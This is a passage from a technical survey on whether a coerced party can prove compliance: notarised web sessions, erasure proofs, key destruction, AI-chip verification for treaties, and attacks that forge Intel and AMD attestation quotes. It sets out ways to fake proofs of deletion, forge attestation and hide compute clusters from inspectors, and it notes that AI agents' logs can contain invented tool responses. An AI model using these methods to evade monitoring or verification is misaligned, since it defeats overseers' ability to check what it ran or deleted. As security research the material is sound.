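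*πCreds* reports that several such systems are in commercial use. TLSNotary has not reached version 1.0. The status page *TLSNotary*, from its developer PSE, lists work on TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, as paused. A target whose bank accepted only TLS 1.3 would need another tool.

The same idea could make AI agents' logs more reliable, since these can contain invented responses from outside tools. *VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes having a notary take part in an agent's connections to outside services. A log entry for a call to the bank would then include evidence that the response came from the bank, although the agent could still make other calls without the notary.

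### Sensors and actuators

Some demands concern physical objects, such as closing a valve or switching off a machine, and no website records whether the target has complied. The target can attach an attested sensor, which signs its readings together with a nonce. But the sensor measures only what is in front of it. For example, an owner could hide a fire by moving De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues' fire sensor to another room, and its proof would still be valid. Similarly, a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a screen showing a closed valve while the real valve is open.

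The demander can make staging harder by asking for something unpredictable in the scene. If the target has to place a sheet of paper beside the valve showing a number the demander has just chosen, it can't reuse an old photograph. The number works like a nonce, but it doesn't show that the valve is the right one. The demander could also ask for readings from several sensors that should agree, such as a camera at the valve and a flow meter downstream, so that the target would have to fake them all consistently.

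Actuators, the devices that carry out physical actions, have the opposite problem. An attested controller can prove that it sent the signal to close a valve, but not that the valve closed, because the target may have disconnected the motor. A sensor on the valve can report its position, but the target could stage that reading too. The evidence is much better if the demander, or someone it trusts, owns and installs the sensor, but it then depends mainly on who had access to the sensor and much less on attestation.

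### Contracts that pay for a demanded act

The closest research precedents concern people paid to do something who must prove they did it. To encourage work on defences, Juels, Kosba and Shi (2016), in *The Ring of Gyges*, studied how criminals might misuse smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can hold money and pay it out automatically. They asked whether a contract could be "commission-fair", meaning roughly that either the crime takes place and the perpetrator is paid, or neither happens.

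They looked at three kinds of contract, with very different degrees of evidence:

- Leaking secret documents: Ethereum's programming language at the time could already run such a contract efficiently.
- Stealing a private key: they built and timed the cryptographic proof that a delivered key was the right one. Producing it took about two minutes for a common type of key, and checking it took about a hundredth of a second. Running the contract efficiently would have required features that Ethereum did not yet have.
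- Physical and other outside acts: they wrote out a contract for defacing a website and estimated its running cost, but it relied on a signed data feed that would report the site's contents. They only described how the idea might extend to physical crimes.

For the third kind, they formally defined fairness but did not prove security, because that would have required modeling the physical world. The contract can check the feed's signature, but it relies on the feed to report whether the act took place. To avoid paying the wrong person, the contract requires the perpetrator to commit in advance to a detail that the feed can later confirm. Most compellent demands don't need this commitment, since a demander who wants the hospital paid has little reason to care who paid it.

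A simple version of the key-theft contract pays whoever delivers the correct private key. The key's owner could cancel the key and then deliver it to collect the reward. The exchange would be fair in the narrow sense that both sides delivered what the contract specified, but the buyer would get a worthless key. Juels and colleagues therefore had to define fairness separately for each kind of act. A demander likewise has to specify what must still be true after the target complies, because a target ordered to hand over a password could hand over the right one and change it an hour later.

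A contract can also make the buyer's promise reliable, because it already holds the reward. A threat is harder to automate this way. A demander could deposit money that it would lose if it carried out the threat after the target complied, but the contract would then need evidence of the harm, which also occurs outside the machine.

### Buying votes with trusted hardware

The second precedent comes from voting. In an ordinary secret ballot, someone who sells a vote can take the money and vote as they please. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) describes how Benaloh and Tuinstra objected to early electronic voting schemes that gave voters a cryptographic receipt showing how they voted. A receipt would make it much easier to buy votes or coerce voters. Later researchers therefore tried to design systems in which voters can't prove how they voted, even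 if they want to.

Targets have a reason to be wary of good proof, because a target that can prove compliance may escape the present threat but also becomes more attractive to threaten in the future.

Blockchain votes often give the buyer such proof. Many take place in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups whose members vote on decisions, usually with one vote per token they own. Hacking Distributed published a working contract that bought votes in one existing system by holding people's coins during the vote, voting with them and then returning them. That contract used no trusted hardware. The post also described an unimplemented design for a "Dark DAO", a hidden vote-buying group whose voters would use attested wallet software that could not vote against the buyer's wishes. It noted that the same hardware could be used to force people to vote a certain way, as well as to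 pay them for their votes.

*DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) presented the first working prototype, which used a blockchain whose programs run inside Intel SGX. The trusted hardware holds the voter's private key and lets the buyer use it for one agreed vote and the owner use it for everything else. The voter gets paid if and only if the buyer gets control of that vote. The voter's fees came to about a third of a cent. The security analysis assumed ideal hardware and left out side channels. The team did not consider Dark DAOs a threat at the time, because existing DAOs were so centralised that large-scale bribery was unnecessary. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a general wallet that can rent out or share many kinds of blockchain assets, and used it to build a fuller Dark DAO.

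Both prototypes paid for votes, so they are evidence about bribery, and it is an extrapolation to say they would work with threats. They still show an important exception to the difficulty of proving outside acts, because casting one of these votes consists of signing a message. If the hardware controls the only usable key, it can guarantee what gets signed, and the buyer doesn't have to rely on a report that the voter signed it. Someone still has to submit the vote, as with a payment order. The guarantee also fails if the voter signed a contrary vote beforehand or kept a copy of the key, and proving sole control of a key is as hard as proving that no copy of a file survives.

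*Liquefaction* also discusses a defence called complete knowledge, in which each voter must prove that they have unrestricted use of their own key. A voter whose key is held under a buyer's conditions would fail that test.

### Demands that the demander can observe directly

Hacking Distributed points out that the voting system it attacked published a full record of who had voted which way, so a buyer could check compliance by reading it. Many compellent demands are equally easy to check:

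| Demand | What the demander can check | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the demander | Its own account | The target reverses the payment |
| Pay a third party by bank transfer | The recipient's word, or a bank statement | The recipient lies, or the target reverses the payment |
| Send cryptocurrency to a given address | The public blockchain | Someone else controls the address |
| Publish a statement or take down a web page | The website | The target changes it back |
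| Vote a certain way in a public ballot | The published record | The target changes its vote before the ballot closes |
| Hand over a file or password | Whether the file opens or the password works | The file is incomplete, or the target changes the password |

Attestation adds little to any of these checks, and it would not prevent most of the failures in the last column. A demander can handle some of those failures by keeping the threat in place until the payment is final or the ballot has closed, but others require repeated checks.

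The target can also fake what the demander observes directly. A target ordered to take down a web page could block only the demander's computers and leave the page up for everyone else. The demander should check the page from several places that the target doesn't recognise. To confirm a payment to a third party, it should contact the recipient using details it found independently, since the target could supply a false address as easily as a false receipt.

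## Can a machine prove that data was deleted or an activity stopped?

A target ordered to delete a dataset or stop scanning a network has to show that the data or activity is absent from every machine, but attestation covers one machine at a time. Flawless evidence from ten servers does not rule out a copy of a stolen customer file on an eleventh.

One way to prove that data was deleted or an activity stopped is to account for all of a device's capacity. If every bit of its memory holds something else, the old file is not in that memory. If known work took up every hour of a chip's time, the chip did nothing else. Both arguments require the demander to know the total capacity.

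### Proofs of secure erasure

Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, applied this idea to the memory of small sensors. They wanted to clear out any malware before installing new software, without relying on secure hardware. The device has n bits of writable memory, plus a small read-only area for the code that runs the protocol:

1. The verifier generates n random bits and sends them.
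2. The device writes them over its entire writable memory.
3. The device sends all n bits back.
4. The verifier compares them with the originals.

Suppose the device secretly keeps k bits of old data. It then has n − k bits free, which can hold 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different contents. Each of those contents leads to one reply, so the device can answer at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ possible challenges correctly. Its chance of success is therefore at most

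2ⁿ⁻ᵏ / 2ⁿ = 2⁻ᵏ

which is the chance of guessing k random bits. Compression doesn't help, because random data has no patterns to exploit. Perito and Tsudik argued this informally, and Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, used the same kind of counting in a formal proof.

For example, a toy device with 8 bits of memory that hides 3 of them has 5 bits free, so it can answer 32 of the 256 possible challenges, or 1 in 8. A device that hides a single 16-digit card number has to keep about 54 bits, so it succeeds about once in 18 quadrillion attempts. This bound does not depend on the size of the memory.

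Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device reply with a short keyed hash of the random data. An ordinary hash would be insecure because the device could compute it as the data arrived and throw the data away. The key is the last part of the data sent, so the device has to store everything else until the key arrives. On a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds and computing the keyed hash took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the hash function.

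To save more time, the device can hash only a random sample of its memory. Perito and Tsudik consider a sensor with 5,120 blocks of memory and a verifier that checks 512 of them. By their formula, this check would catch a device that had kept 51 blocks about 99.4 percent of the time (the paper prints 99.94). But if the device had kept a single block, the check would catch it only 10 percent of the time, and one 128-byte block can hold a customer's name, address and card number. Sampling is therefore much better suited to finding malware than to enforcing a demand for deletion.

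### Why the proof fails for a server

Perito and Tsudik assume that the verifier knows how much memory the device has and that nobody has altered its hardware. They note that software alone cannot give these assurances if the hardware has been modified. A server's owner can add a disk in minutes, and solid-state drives have spare capacity that the operating system can't see. Filling a server's storage would also erase everything else on it. Sending 10 terabytes of random data would take over two hours on a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second.

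They also assume that the device gets no outside help during the protocol, and they suggest jamming its radio to prevent it. A networked server could keep the customer file, forward the random data to a second machine and fetch it back when asked. Trujillo-Rasua (2019) proved in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* that no protocol is secure if the helper can be arbitrarily close to the verifier, but that a secure protocol exists if the helper must stay some minimum distance away, however small.

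Bursuc and colleagues designed three such protocols. Once the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks one at a time and measures how long each reply takes. A distant helper cannot supply missing blocks in time. But a signal can travel 150 kilometres and back in a thousandth of a second, and internet delays often vary by more than that. A demander timing replies over the internet couldn't tell whether they came from the server's own disk or one in the next rack, so it would need a trusted device close to the server.

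The timed protocols also allow the device to keep more data. With 71 questions, they guarantee that it has erased at least 90 percent of its memory, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. The remaining 10 percent of a server's disk could hold a very large number of customer records.

Even a perfect proof of erasure doesn't rule out earlier copies. If the target copied the file to another disk last week, it can erase the server today and still have the file.

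These protocols also don't aim to make erasure irreversible. Bursuc and colleagues distinguish them from tools that destroy data so thoroughly that a forensic laboratory can't recover it. The distinction hardly matters for cleaning malware off a sensor, because malware that the device has overwritten can no longer run, but it does matter when the target keeps the disk and wants the data back.

### Tests on three microcontrollers

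Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, ran seven of these protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, the F5529, FR5994 and CC2652. The verifier was a laptop about a metre away, connected over Bluetooth.

Some of the protocols send the device enough random data to fill its memory. Others, including two known as DFKP and KK, send a short seed from which the device computes the filling itself. Five of the seven show the range of results, each with the fastest hash function tested:

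| Protocol | Memory it guarantees to erase | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik, with a keyed hash | All | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s |
| DFKP | All | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |
| KK | 1/32 | 16.7 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | 90% | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, short seed (lighter version) | 90% | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s |

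No protocol was best on every device. Perito and Tsudik's protocol was among the fastest on the first two chips but slow on the CC2652, which has the fastest processor of the three. Gil-Pons and colleagues attribute this to the chip's newer version of Bluetooth, which adds more overhead to each message. DFKP did well because the devices had very little memory. Its running time grows with the square of the memory size, so it would be far too slow for a server's disk.

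These figures come from performance tests that erased only a fixed block of memory, at most 8 of the 440 kilobytes on the CC2652, because a larger block risked overwriting memory that the running program needed. The team notes that anyone deploying the protocols would have to adapt the code.

Devices with trusted hardware can instead prove erasure through attestation. *PURE* (De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2019) obtains proofs of erasure for low-end devices from a formally verified attestation scheme. As with the other protocols, each proof covers a single device.

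### Deleting data by destroying its key

A target that can't prove it erased every copy of a large file may still be able to prove it erased the file's encryption key. Nobody can read a properly encrypted file without the key, so destroying the only copy of the key in effect deletes every encrypted copy of the file, including forgotten backups. A key is usually only a few dozen to a few hundred bytes long and can stay inside a trusted execution environment for its whole life.

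The process would go as follows:

1. A program in an enclave generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in a quote.
2. The data's supplier checks the quote and encrypts the data so that only the private key can unlock it.
3. The program works on the data inside the enclave and never releases the private key or the readable data.
4. When the demander orders deletion, the program overwrites the private key. It then obtains a final quote containing a statement that it has done so and the demander's nonce.

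The final quote is good evidence if the demander has read the program and confirmed that it can't produce the statement without first erasing the key.

This only works if the data has been confined to the enclave from the start. It would not work for the stolen customer file, because the target has already had it in readable form. Encrypting the file now and destroying the key would leave any earlier readable copies untouched. But a company that lends a dataset to a contractor could insist on this arrangement before handing it over, and later get good proof of deletion. The company may still have its own copy, which the contractor isn't responsible for deleting.

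Destroying the key doesn't affect anything the program has already released. For example, if the program used the data to train an AI model and released the model, some of the data may be recoverable from the model.

### Restored states, clones and monotonic counters

An enclave's memory is lost when the power goes off, so programs often save their state to disk. On SGX, a program can *seal* its state, which means encrypting it with a key that the processor derives from the program's identity and a secret in the chip. The operating system can't decrypt the sealed file, but it can copy it.

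This allows a rollback attack. The target saves a copy of the sealed file, has the program destroy its key, and sends the resulting quote to the demander. It then restarts the program with the old file, which still contains the key. The target can now read the data again, even though the quote was accurate when the hardware signed it.

A *monotonic counter*, which can go up but never down, can prevent this. Suppose the counter stands at 7 and the program writes that number into its sealed state. To delete the key, the program raises the counter to 8 before it requests the final quote. If the target later restores the old sealed state, the program stops because the 7 stored there doesn't match the 8 on the counter.

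TPMs have such counters, but the target controls the software that carries messages between the enclave and the TPM. The program must therefore check that each reading is authentic, current and from the right TPM. If the demander instead ran the counter on its own server, the target couldn't tamper with it, but the demander could block the program at any time by not replying.

The target can also clone the program by starting two copies from the same sealed file. One copy destroys its key and obtains the final quote, while the other keeps running with the key in memory. Both have the same launch measurement. In the formal model by Pass and colleagues, each copy has its own random identifier, but an SGX quote doesn't include such an identifier unless the program adds it.

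To stop this attack, the program has to check the counter every time it uses the key, which slows it down. Checking only at start-up isn't enough, because the second copy started while the counter was at 7. Even with a check at every use, the second copy's memory still contains the key, and a target able to extract secrets from the chip could recover it.

The simplest solution is never to save the private key. Then there is no old state to restore, and any new copy of the program generates a different key. But a power cut also destroys the key, so this solution suits only data that the supplier can send again. In a confidential virtual machine, the demander must also rule out migration, in which a cloud operator moves a running virtual machine and its memory to another computer. TDX and SEV-SNP both include the migration setting in the attestation.

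### Sole control of an account or key

Passwords are easier to deal with than customer records because changing a password makes every old copy useless. A target told to give up control of an online account therefore doesn't have to prove that it has forgotten the old password.

Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes a 2024 experiment that used this approach to give an AI agent its own Twitter account. The experiment, run with members of Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, put the agent in a TDX virtual machine that allowed no logins. The developers gave the program the password to an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it generated.

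The program then logged in to Twitter, changed that password too and linked the Twitter account to the email account. It removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, since the developers could have used any of these to get back in. Immediately after resetting the password, it obtained a quote with the account's name in the data field. Anyone who had read the published code could conclude from the quote that the program had taken over that account.

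The evidence had several limits, most of which the developers pointed out:

- The program was designed to reveal the passwords to them after seven days, so they gave up control for only a week.
- An outside company ran the language model, and the developers had to trust it to do so faithfully.
- They could not alter the program, but they could switch off the machine.

Twitter or the email provider could also have restored the developers' access, and the quote would not have revealed this.

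A target ordered to stop posting from an account could use the same method to hand the account to a program that never posts. This would be fairly good evidence that posting from that account had stopped, but the target could open another one.

Cryptocurrency keys are different because, on most blockchains, the owner of an ordinary address can't change its key. The owner can instead generate a new key inside trusted hardware and move the money to the new address. Austgen and colleagues, whose wallet holds its keys in such hardware, point out that a policy on how the keys are used can also make funds provably inaccessible.

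A proof of complete knowledge, the defence against vote buying, is the opposite kind of proof, since it shows that someone can use a key without restriction. A demander might want one after ordering a target to take back a key from a vote buyer's hardware. An ordinary proof that someone knows a secret isn't enough, because the hardware could produce one without giving the target free use of the key.

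*SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) describes two earlier papers in which a person proves they know a secret by computing so many hashes that restricted hardware could handle only a fraction of them. The person must therefore see the inputs to the rest, and those inputs are enough to work out the secret. The earlier papers suggested using outdated Bitcoin-mining machines to compute the hashes. *SPoCK* requires the hashes to be computed one after another, so far fewer are needed and standard hardware may be enough.

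A proof of complete knowledge doesn't help show that data was deleted. It shows that the target has a secret, but not that anyone else lacks it. No similar test can show that the target has no copy, because a target with a copy can always act as if it had none.

### Proving what AI chips did

The most developed proposals for proving that an activity has stopped come from research on limiting AI training. Training the largest models requires thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle count.

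Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that would let governments check that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run. It has three parts:

- On the chip: attested firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- At the data centre: the owner keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate weights.
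- In the supply chain: governments track chips so that nobody can secretly build up a large stock.

Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the owner for the training transcript behind each snapshot of weights. They then check, without seeing the owner's secrets, that the training described would have produced those weights. A snapshot with no valid transcript points to an undeclared run. Inspectors therefore establish that no forbidden run took place partly by verifying what the chips did instead.

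Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a forbidden run used 1,000 of an owner's 100,000 chips and left a snapshot on each. If inspectors check 300 chips, the chance that the sample includes none of those 1,000 is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 percent. Checking 600 reduces it to about 0.2 percent.

Shavit presented this as a high-level design with several unsolved technical problems. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold by 2023 might be impossible to locate or to equip with the necessary security features. The system also covers only training. Once a forbidden run has produced a model, its owner can copy the weights without being detected, and a demand to delete the model has the same problems as a demand to delete any other file.

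Later proposals rely less on chip records alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would limit the speed of connections between chips, because large training runs need faster connections than running a finished model does. It says that reasonable assurance would probably also require some combination of tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms built into the chips and on-site inspectors. If these measures don't give enough certainty, the draft would require the chips to be switched off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. A shutdown is the easiest kind of stop to verify, as long as the inspectors know where the chips are.

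### Undeclared chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight sets of proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail first. They thought monitoring known chips and tracking new ones was feasible, since only a handful of companies can make the most advanced kinds. But inspectors who can't find hidden facilities monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show".

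The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

Another way to find hidden chips is to look for the buildings that house them, but smaller facilities are harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a facility's size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The last column below assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak.

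| Size of cluster | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of that size | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on something the size of a 12-metre container | 290 days |

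A cluster that satellites would probably miss could therefore exceed the treaty's limit in about a month. In one test, an automated satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if someone is, even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out.

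*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists other ways to find hidden clusters, including inspections, suppliers' records and news reports, but expects that well-guarded sites, such as underwater ones, would be hard to find this way. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater data centre large enough to train a leading model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that an adversary could instead split a training run among several small data centres, and that improvements in distributed training may make it hard to exempt even sites with a few hundred chips from monitoring.

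Partial monitoring still makes cheating harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests checking that every publicly available model matches a reported training run. This could expose a developer that released a forbidden model, but not a developer that kept one secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a violator that develops a banned training method on a small hidden cluster. To use the method at full scale, the violator would probably need a large data centre, where inspectors would be watching.

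Hardware scarcity doesn't help verify that someone has stopped scanning a network, because any cheap computer can scan and nobody can account for all of them. If the demander owns the scanned network, its traffic records are better evidence than any attestation quote. They would show whether the scans had stopped, but if scans continued from a rented server, the demander might not be able to tell whether the target of the demand was running them.

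## Can the owner of a machine forge its attestation?

Every hardware-signed proof depends on the machine's owner being unable to make the hardware sign a false statement. Intel and AMD try to guarantee this against an owner who controls the machine's software, but not against one who attaches equipment to its memory, and a target that owns the machine can do both.

The two chip makers restated that limit in October 2025, after researchers extracted keys from protected memory using a device that cost under $1,000. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers such attacks out of scope. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave the same answer to another team whose attack needs access to the motherboard.

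A threat model lists the attackers a product should withstand and what they can do. In slides on attestation, AMD treats the cloud provider as untrusted. The provider may misconfigure the machine or launch a customer's virtual machine incorrectly, and AMD relies on it only to keep the service available. AMD's threat model therefore includes an operator who rewrites the server's start-up firmware, but not one who tampers with its memory modules. Leaving out memory tampering may be reasonable for a large cloud company, but a target under threat can open its own server at any time.

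### Reading, altering and forging

Attacks on trusted hardware can damage evidence in three ways:

- Reading: the attacker learns what a protected program holds in memory.
- Altering: the attacker changes what a protected program does while it runs.
- Forging: the attacker obtains a valid quote for software that never ran.

The owner's ability to read a protected program's memory often doesn't weaken the proof. Suppose the demander orders the target to run a public program on the target's own data, and the program puts a hash of its output in the quote. A target that can read all of the program's memory learns only what it could have learned by running the program unprotected, and the quote is still accurate.

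Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2017) built a theory on this observation in *Sealed-Glass Proofs*. They imagined an enclave with glass walls, whose owner can see everything inside except the attestation key but can't change anything. The owner can still use such an enclave to prove something to someone else. For example, a researcher who has found a way to break into a program could run the attack inside the enclave and obtain a quote confirming that it worked. A buyer would then know the attack was real before paying for it. The enclave wouldn't need to hide the attack from the researcher, who already had it.

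A leak ruins the evidence when it exposes a secret that the target must not have. The most important such secret is the hardware's attestation key, because a target with that key can sign any quote. Another is the program's private key. If the program puts the matching public key in its quote and later signs log entries, a target that has read the private key can forge those entries. Similarly, destroying an encryption key doesn't prove that data was deleted if the target copied the key first. A leak of the demander's confidential data would harm the demander but wouldn't invalidate the proof.

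Altering a computation can make a genuine quote misleading. *StackWarp* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD processors that changes the stack pointer inside a protected virtual machine. A program uses the stack pointer to find its working data and the place to continue after a subtask. A host that can change it could, in principle, make a deletion tool skip the deletion and still report success. The launch measurement would be correct because the right program did start.

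The target can forge a quote by extracting a signing key and using it on any computer, or by leaving the key in the chip and changing the stored measurement before the hardware signs it. A stolen key is more versatile, but a demander can't easily detect either forgery, since both produce a signature that passes every check.

### Foreshadow

In *Foreshadow*, an early and influential case, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) extracted an attestation key from an Intel SGX machine using software alone.

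To save time, processors may begin an instruction before checking that the program is allowed to carry it out, then discard the result if it isn't. The discarded work still leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Another program can detect these traces by timing its own memory accesses, which makes the cache a side channel, an unintended source of information. Intel's chips would briefly let a forbidden instruction work with an enclave's data if that data was in the cache. By repeating this, researchers read the memory of Intel's own quoting enclave, including the key that signs quotes.

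The theft was especially damaging because SGX then used anonymous group signatures, so a single compromised machine could have supplied false quotes for many others. Intel changed the microcode, the processor's low-level instructions, and gave updated machines new keys. Under DCAP, Intel can revoke one machine's stolen key without affecting other machines, but only after it learns of the theft. An owner who has extracted a key from its own server has no reason to report it.

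### Extracting keys from memory traffic

Two attacks published in October 2025 extract keys by recording the traffic between the processor and its memory. Both use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket.

The traffic is encrypted, but on Intel's and AMD's servers the encryption is deterministic, so the same value written to the same address always looks the same. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the data but can recognise a value it has seen at that address before. If a program writes one of a few possible values, the eavesdropper can list their encrypted forms and use the list to identify each value as the program writes it.

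A signing program makes choices of this kind. To sign a message, it picks a fresh secret number k and uses it in a long calculation, handling a few bits at a time. If it takes four bits at a time, each step looks up one of 16 prepared values, so recognising the value reveals four bits of k. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s·k = z + r·d (mod n)

Here z comes from the message's hash, n is a public constant and d is the private key. Anyone who has the message and its signature knows everything except k and d. Ignoring the modulus, suppose that s = 4, z = 6 and r = 2, so that 4k = 6 + 2d. Many pairs of k and d fit this equation. If the eavesdropper learns that k is 5, however, d must be 7. An eavesdropper who learns k for a single signature can therefore calculate the private key.

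The WireTap attack used this weakness against SGX servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the team built its interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and extracted the key that signs DCAP quotes. The extraction took under 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

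In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Their equipment also cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000, and they assembled it with tweezers and ordinary soldering irons. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

The team extracted a key one level above the quote-signing key in the certificate chain. Intel certifies this key for each machine, and the machine uses it to certify its attestation keys. With it, the team could certify attestation keys they had made themselves, then use those to sign SGX or TDX quotes on any computer, without protected hardware.

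The key came from a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status, meaning it had every available security update. A demander who followed all the usual advice would still accept the forgery. The certificate chain leads to Intel, the version numbers are current, and the nonce is fresh because the forger signs after receiving it.

Chuang and colleagues could also pass off another computer's GPU attestation as their own. The demander relies on the attested virtual machine to show that the GPU in the report is the one doing the work. If that virtual machine's quote is forged, a report from any genuine GPU will be accepted. The team ran a programming tool and a chatbot interface without any protection, and both passed Nvidia's check. A target ordered to run a certain model on a protected GPU could likewise present a convincing report and run something else.

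Several cryptocurrency systems rely on trusted hardware to constrain its owners, much as a demander would. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month, uses TDX so that participants needn't trust its operators. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator could extract its secrets and profit from other users' pending transactions without detection. In Secret, a network for private smart contracts, every participating machine's enclave holds the same master key. The team obtained that key by attacking the application on one machine directly, without extracting Intel's attestation keys.

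The result on AMD's processors was more limited. Chuang and colleagues report extracting only signing keys that belonged to software inside a virtual machine, although the blog Unmitigated Risk lists AMD's attestation keys among those that TEE.fail extracted. AMD's quotes come from a separate security processor with its own internal memory, which probably explains why the attack did not extract the attestation keys. On an AMD machine, a target could therefore impersonate a program whose key it had extracted but could not use this method to sign a false quote.

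### DDRop and the missing guarantee of freshness

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged a measurement without extracting any key. Their interposer board can interfere with memory traffic as well as record it. Its parts cost $159, not counting research and assembly, and someone can install it in minutes. After that, the attacker works entirely in software.

Server memory encryption lets the processor check that data from memory is properly encrypted, but not that it is the latest version. The DDRop attack makes the memory module discard chosen writes without alerting the processor, so old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly.

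On Intel TDX, trusted firmware keeps a table of the memory each protected virtual machine may use, and clears new parts of the table before use. If the interposer discards the write that clears a part, the firmware uses old entries that the attacker prepared. These entries give the attacker's virtual machine access to memory it should not be able to access, including the record of its own launch measurement. The attacker replaces that measurement with the one for an approved virtual machine and requests a quote, and the hardware signs a genuine quote containing the false measurement.

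The attacker's position in this experiment closely matches the target's, because the attacker starts its own virtual machine and passes it off as another rather than spying on a customer's. A target could run a program that does nothing and obtain the quote that the demander expects from the deletion tool.

TDX has an optional stronger mode that checks memory for tampering. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team read another virtual machine's memory and switched that machine into debug mode only under the weaker default mode. Forging the measurement works in both modes because the attacker's own virtual machine and its record share an encryption key. The interposer also interferes with protected memory on SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, but the team reports forged attestation only on TDX.

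DDRop is harder to notice than earlier DDR5 interposers because it runs at the memory's full speed, while they had to slow the memory down. This helps a dishonest technician who has to hide the interposer from an employer. It matters less to a target that owns the server, which only has to hide the interposer from a demander on the other side of a network.

### Forging AMD reports with firmware and a hypervisor

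Researchers have forged attestation reports on AMD's processors without tampering with the memory modules. They needed control of the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and usually of the firmware that starts the machine. A target that owns its server controls both, and AMD's threat model treats both as hostile.

An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. At start-up, the security processor uses this network to write a table recording who owns each page of memory. The table keeps the hypervisor out of protected virtual machines. But the machine's ordinary firmware, which AMD does not trust, sets up part of the network's routing.

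In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) changed the firmware to leave the routing unlocked. They then diverted the security processor's writes, so the table never received its protective settings. The security processor did not detect this, and start-up finished normally. The hypervisor could then change protected records, including the one that holds each virtual machine's measurement.

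To test the forgery, the researchers started an approved virtual machine and recorded its measurement. They then started an altered one and requested its report, which correctly showed a different measurement. Every time they overwrote the stored value, a new report matched the approved virtual machine.

They also switched on debug mode in a virtual machine after it had passed attestation, which let them read and change its memory. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, and the virtual machine could not detect failures. Over 1,006 trials, the attack needed 1.97 attempts on average and took 1.6 milliseconds. A target could use this to defeat a proof of deletion. The approved program would run and the first quote would be true, but the target could copy the encryption key before the program destroyed it.

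Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker, which would block the modified version. That protection is separate from SEV-SNP, and a target that chooses its own server can buy a board without it, as Schlüter and colleagues did. They ran the attack on one current processor, an EPYC 9135. AMD has released patches for that generation and the two before it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

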